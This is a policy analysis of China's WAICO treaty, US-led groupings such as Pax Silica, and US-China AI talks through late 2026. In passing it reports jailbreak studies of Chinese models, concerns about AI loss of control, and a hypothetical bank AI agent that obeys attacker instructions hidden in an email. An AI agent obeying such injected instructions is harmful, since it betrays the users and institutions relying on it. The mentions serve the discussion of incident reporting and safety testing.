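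Caster's argument is a forecast, and it concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far more ambition than impact. Brazil and South Africa, whose constitutions protect free speech, could object to a standard that conflicted with those protections. The course materials for officials and the first draft standards should show whether Caster is right. A standard for "safe" content that counted criticism of a government as a hazard would be strong evidence for the forecast.

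### Standards and products

In early August, WAICO looked to Blablová like a way to bring together activities that China already carried out with individual countries. In Blablová's view, it would serve China by bringing in more partners and opening channels for Chinese AI, and norms and standards might then spread with the infrastructure and the models. Blablová thinks that treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may therefore be the wrong starting point.

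If a country's hospital network, for example, builds its records system around a Chinese model, it also takes on that model's data formats and safety filters. The health ministry may later write its rules to fit that system, so the country could end up following a Chinese standard it voted against in WAICO's Council.

Chatham House sees China's models and diplomacy as supporting each other, since its governance proposals would lack traction without models that people want to use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO is a pathway for pushing developing countries onto China's AI stack. But Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations had not been particularly successful, and wanted to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that this one was gaining traction.

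A fair objection is that Chinese models were spreading before the treaty existed. Participants in the Brookings–CEPS discussion thought China had built capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. They described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. If they are right, the organization adds little to China's commercial influence.

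In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), state television said in a question that The Economist had called China's open-source AI a trap. A downloaded model creates little dependence because it keeps working if relations worsen. A service that runs on Chinese computers, or a data centre that only a Chinese company can maintain, creates much more. The contracts that members sign through WAICO's matching platform will therefore matter more than the number of downloads.

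The strategy may also be bad business. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, told CEIAS that China wants to make open-weight systems the global default. But when anyone can run a model, nobody can charge much extra for it, and fierce competition among Chinese companies, though good for customers while it lasts, keeps cutting margins. García Herrero doubts that the companies will have the money to sustain the race. WAICO could help them a little by finding customers who will pay for installation and support.

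### What China says about severe risks and human control

Safety features less in WAICO's treaty than in the arguments of the organization's supporters and critics. The treaty mentions the risks of AI in its statement of the organization's purposes, but none of the functions it lists is specifically about safety. Members could address safety through the function on rules and standards.

The chair's statement is more detailed. In it, China says that leading AI companies should be prudent in their research, give their models "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. China warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids and telephone networks. It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace what the agents did. In a passage about terrorists and organized crime, China proposes global crisis-management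 mechanisms.

This is a real change from the 2025 action plan, which did not treat frontier models as a category. But a chair's statement does not commit the other governments that attended. The paragraph on WAICO gives the organization only the job of helping developing countries catch up in innovation, use and governance. China does not propose that WAICO check guardrails or run the crisis mechanisms.

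Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it when discussing future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks, which could refer to flaws in a model's design, from "secondary" ones. But Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

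In Chinese policy, "human control" can mean cybersecurity, political control or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House reads it as control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A regulator that can stop a company from releasing a model may help with safety, but it can use the same power to remove political criticism. Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a familiar complaint about American export controls. A government could use that argument against a restriction that has a sound safety reason.

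Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes the safety of AI models more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier. When those models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now China wants to look like a credible leader to people such as the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN in 2025 for binding limits on AI. Lu leaves open whether China will act on its words, and notes that its requirements for the underlying models are still modest. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If Schaefer is right, the change will come from Chinese law, which can bind Moonshot and DeepSeek without WAICO.

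### What an organization without the United States could do

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel. Of the two countries, only China is in WAICO. The organization cannot require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to test a model, delay it or report an accident, and China does not need a treaty to give such orders to its own companies, so WAICO will probably have very little direct effect on how anyone trains a frontier model. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a more powerful World AI Cooperation Organization that would harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance, but the countries that met in Shanghai are not known to have given WAICO any power to monitor.

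WAICO could have more effect on how people use the models. Many members are likely to run Chinese open-weight systems. The UN panel warns that malicious users can cause lasting harm with published models, for example by generating sophisticated malware. It also says communities need much more capacity to assess and adapt open models safely. Few WAICO members have that capacity now, so the organization could help with testing, incident sharing and training.

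Blablová cites studies in which jailbreaks worked more often on some leading Chinese models than on comparable Western ones, as they did on DeepSeek's models in US government tests. More rigorous testing through WAICO could make these models safer everywhere, including in countries outside it. China has people who could do this testing. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, but it did so at a UN summit in Geneva rather than through WAICO.

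Testing under WAICO would be convincing if the organization published its methods along with results that embarrassed Chinese companies, and if one of those companies then fixed or delayed a model. Certificates would prove little if every Chinese model received one. They could even do harm if members recognized one another's assessments, as China has proposed, because approval from one lax laboratory could then give a model access to every member's market.

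Sharing incident reports requires less trust. If an AI agent at a bank in Kazakhstan obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, a bank in Kenya that uses the same model would want to know that week. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states rarely begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with narrow, practical measures that rivals could share without agreeing on ideology. The paper lists incident reporting and testing before deployment among the measures that would suit frontier AI.

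The incident reports would have to be compatible with those of other countries to be combined. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and the OECD has a classification that WAICO could adopt. A useful system would include failures of Chinese models, since collecting only the failures of American products would make it propaganda. It would also warn non-members and lead to repairs that outsiders could verify.

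Training might do the most good for the least money. If China used a tenth of its 5,000 promised places to teach model testing, 500 people would learn it over five years, or about four for each developing country. A team of four cannot evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but it can run published tests in the local language and warn a minister when a system is unfit for a hospital. Many governments have nobody who can do this. The course lists will show whether China teaches model testing, and the graduates' later decisions will show whether they feel free to reject a Chinese product.

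## Washington's answer and China's ratification, September to December 2026

The United States wants governments that turn down Chinese products to choose American suppliers instead. By the autumn of 2026 it had a supply-chain grouping called Pax Silica, a looser declaration called the AI Opportunity statement, and a programme to promote exports of American AI. None was based on a treaty, so countries could take part without ratifying anything.

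### What Pax Silica asks and gives

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. The EU is one of them (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). In September, Lithuania's foreign minister said his country also planned to join (Daily Baltic, *Budrys*, 2026).

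Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against overcapacity and dumping, and help each other enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They name no country, but Western governments usually make these complaints about China. Most of the declaration's verbs are weak, such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". A signatory could keep buying Huawei equipment without breaking a rule, though doing so would go against the spirit of the declaration.

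In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The technologies they want to work on together include frontier models. The phrase "trusted partners" appeared in this American-led document six months before the Evian summit. Although Japan and Britain were founders, the 12 June order against Anthropic cut off their users along with all other foreigners.

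The money has been slow to appear. On 26 March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet, searched federal records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) but could not establish how much of this sum Congress had approved or the department had spent.

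On 12 August the department also invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama as the first part of a "Silicon Highway". The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to identify risky cargo, and speed up customs for qualifying companies. Applications closed after eight days. The department offered up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had won an award.

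In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an assessment for the think tank ORF America, Bean points out that tracking shipments in real time could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. A port that joined for faster customs might then end up enforcing American chip rules.

Bean supported Pax Silica but found "few tangible outcomes to date". One was a project with Stanford University on training people for the AI industry. A planned industrial park in the Philippines still lacked final agreements with companies. Bean wanted firm investments or a line in the US budget by the first anniversary in December 2026. He warned that Pax Silica would lose ground to China if partners saw no clear benefit.

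### The AI Opportunity statement and American exports

At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 and 26 June, 35 countries and regions signed the AI Opportunity statement, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It requires less of its signatories than the Pax Silica Declaration does. In the full text, the ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and more private investment in data centres. They offer no money and create no permanent body, and the text does not forbid them to join another organization.

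The signatories support "trusted" models, both open and closed, but do not define "trusted". One government could therefore count a Chinese open-weight model it had tested itself as trusted, while another could exclude every Chinese model.

They also plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. This connects the statement with the US export programme Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Under the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, the Commerce Department must invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and insurance. Sellers must still obey export controls.

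A country that bought such a package would get a working system, perhaps on cheap credit, and would need few engineers of its own to assemble it. A free Chinese model, by contrast, comes without the computers or the people to run it. But the package's buyer would depend on American companies for every part of the system.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they agree to | What they can expect |
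|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories | Reduce risky dependencies and help enforce technology rules | Joint projects and an effort to share technology |
| AI Opportunity statement | 35 signatories | Support light regulation and private investment | Cooperation on research, computing and exports |
| American AI export programme | Buyers abroad | Buy American packages under US export rules | Complete systems, possibly with US financing |
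| WAICO | 38 founding members | Pay yearly contributions once bound by the treaty | A vote, training and help finding suppliers |

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November a smaller group within Pax Silica, made up of the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The State Department's announcement calls it the "SI" supply chain, short for "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI. An internal cable extended the name to the department's emails, speeches and websites, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

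The ten governments want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, components and know-how that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The governments call for each country to enforce its own rules on both more strongly, and propose five working groups, including one on the security of AI itself.

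The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The new declaration is more specific than the December 2025 one, and the working groups could give officials a reason to meet regularly. But Bureaucracy Times notes that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and who will pay.

None of the ten is a known signatory of the WAICO treaty. India's signature matters most because India had refused to join WAICO and China cannot easily dismiss India as a rich Western country. According to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an automated summary on a Chinese financial news site, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did.

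The same summary quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as responding on 16 November that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive small circles in AI. China had used almost the same words in its 2023 initiative. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) was blunter, accusing the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

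### The letter to 35 governments

The State Department had considered a much more direct challenge to WAICO in the summer. On 14 August Reuters, citing a US official and an internal document, reported on a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), in The Next Web, recounts the details. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. It describes the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and warns against "duplicative initiatives".

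The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. It mentioned neither China nor WAICO, but Reuters' reporting and the circumstances suggest that it was aimed at WAICO. Kazakhstan had joined both groupings within three weeks, which Reuters said had alarmed Washington. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, says Reuters also reported that countries that signed up for China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition.

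The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Later in August, The Next Web still described the letter as unsent, and no public evidence has emerged that Washington has sent it since. Headlines saying that the United States had told 35 countries to choose therefore overstated the evidence.

The letter would also have asked for more than its recipients had agreed to. If ITIF's count is right, at least ten of the 35 had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Neither that declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement requires a country to stay out of other organizations. Washington could still have excluded countries from future projects, but the threat would have been more persuasive if those projects had already been worth a lot to their members.

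Kazakhstan also had leverage. It holds large quantities of minerals needed to make advanced chips, and the purpose of Pax Silica is to find sources of such minerals outside China. Expelling Kazakhstan would have made that harder.

### Access to American models after Evian

The Evian talks do not appear to have produced a general scheme for trusted partners. Macron had expected ministers to finish work in September on a platform for democracies, but no public text or list of approved countries seems to have followed. Allies regained access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July along with everyone else.

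Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, was slower to return. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the US government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The formal controls had ended two weeks earlier, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign members of Project Glasswing.

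Before the June order, Anthropic ran something like a trusted partner scheme. Through Glasswing, it had given an earlier version of Mythos to 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. The government's order took the choice of foreign users away from Anthropic without setting published criteria for it.

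In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent embassies talking points against the idea that Washington holds a "kill switch" for American technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The worry was reasonable after the events of June, and only a legal limit on such orders or a supplier outside American control would remove it.

Washington's other rules were also hard for allies to understand. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. In October Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Foreign banks and hospitals therefore could not tell how the government would decide when the next model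 was safe to sell abroad.

According to the Times of Oman's summary, the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration recognized the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This is a shared aim and does not give anyone a right to a model. Only three G7 countries, the United States, Japan and Britain, were among the ten original signatories, so the declaration did not settle what France and its neighbours had asked for at Evian.

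### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While competing for partners, the two governments also started talking to each other about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on good practice to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

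An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. The Americans sent technical specialists, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted both sides to send senior officials together with people who understand the models, and to limit the agenda to hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would compare how they test for these dangers and what they do about them, without bargaining over concessions.

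Others hoped for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted an agreement putting some limits on AI development in both countries. The analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines, for example on cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas were premature while the governments trusted each other so little. As an example of a realistic result, they cited Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that policy anyway, so neither had to rely on the other's promise.

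MacCarthy and Schonander would leave three subjects out of the talks: export controls, China's access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open-weight models. This would make the talks easier to start, but they could make little progress on keeping dangerous models from criminals without discussing release decisions, because nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it. Their proposal would allow experts to discuss ways of making open models safer, which both governments need and neither knows how to do reliably.

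Asia Times (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official AI dialogue with China under Trump, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it was losing its lead, and pointed to the partnerships China had just formed in Shanghai. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no progress on chips, and that the United States would return openly to containing China after its elections in early November.

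The talks had some support in the US Congress. On 18 September, a group of House Democrats called for AI diplomacy with China, according to *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026).

After the September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent running in one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials could use the channel to ask quickly whether the first country's government was behind the attack or had lost track of a criminal. That works only if both sides have agreed who answers, what counts as an incident and how much they will reveal, and they have published little about any of this.

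A month later, on 23 October, Wang Yi made a wider proposal, saying that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was speaking to two private Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, who were visiting for a conference in Xiongan, near Beijing. His remarks were more a public signal than a formal proposal to Washington. Xinhua's report does not mention WAICO.

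Wang's idea fits poorly with China's usual position. Xi has objected to the "house rules of a few countries", and China and the United States would be an even smaller group than the G7. WAICO's smaller members might well ask what is left for them to decide if Beijing and Washington draft the rules first. Wang could reply that discussing rules is different from imposing them, and that rules without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

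Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in Shanghai in July. Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

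If Bessent was right, the leaders dealt with a subject that WAICO cannot address, because its treaty covers only civilian AI. But an oral agreement that only one side has described and neither has published is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the leaders of both countries affirmed. Chen's forecast of modest results looks fairly accurate so far. The prediction about containment is harder to judge. The San Francisco Declaration came less than two weeks after the American elections, but Trump held new talks with Xi later that month.

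### Whether there are two closed camps

The American and Chinese groupings compete for members. The governments that signed in San Francisco want to keep sensitive technology from hostile countries, and the draft letter shows that at least some officials in Washington wanted partners to choose between the two. In Global Times remarks quoted by The Next Web, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused the United States of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market.

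In practice, the division between the two groupings is incomplete. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and no report shows that either has expelled it. Bean writes that the second phase of the Silicon Highway would include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica and was one of the first countries to sign the WAICO treaty. The State Department was therefore planning a project with a WAICO founding member in the same month that it drafted a letter against duplicate memberships.

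China's stated doctrine also leaves room for mixed loyalties. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July, China wrote that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. A WAICO member could cite that sentence to defend buying an American data centre, and China would have trouble objecting in public, though it might not like the purchase.

Washington and Beijing do not act as if either camp could manage alone. MacCarthy and Schonander think WAICO and any US-led coalition should proceed separately from the bilateral talks, and this is roughly what happened. The division is real for advanced chips, the strongest American models and the equipment to make both, but most countries could still deal with whomever they liked for training, open-weight models and ordinary AI services.

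### The organization after China's ratification

On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the WAICO treaty. The decision, which Xinhua published in full, is one sentence long and contains no reservations. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China had been the first to ratify and that this showed its "sincere willingness and firm commitment" (translated from Xinhua's report).

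The legislature's approval may not have completed the process. Under China's constitution, the president ratifies a treaty on the basis of the Standing Committee's decision, and then a state usually deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty. Neither Xinhua report mentions a deposit. If China has made one, the treaty still needs two of the three ratifications required for it to take effect. No second ratification appears to have been reported by early December.

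The treaty needs only two more ratifications from the 37 remaining founding members, and a few governments close to China could probably provide them quickly. They had not visibly done so nearly five months after the signing, which may only reflect parliamentary timetables. But the delay suggests that China wanted to ratify first and did not arrange for several countries to ratify on the same day, which would have put the treaty into force at once.

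Guo described the organization as still under preparation, using the same Chinese verb, *choujian*, that Wang Yi had used in June. He said China would work to turn it into a functioning body. He did not name a head or give a budget, staff numbers or a date for the first Council meeting. China does not seem to have announced any of these since.

The Next Web wrote in August that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai. This was most likely a preparatory office, because the treaty's Secretariat cannot legally exist until the treaty takes effect. Such an office can draft rules, look for staff and talk to governments. China can also hold courses for foreign officials in the meantime, as it did before anyone had proposed the organization. But nobody can yet collect members' contributions or elect a chair, and countries cannot submit projects to the Council because it does not exist yet.
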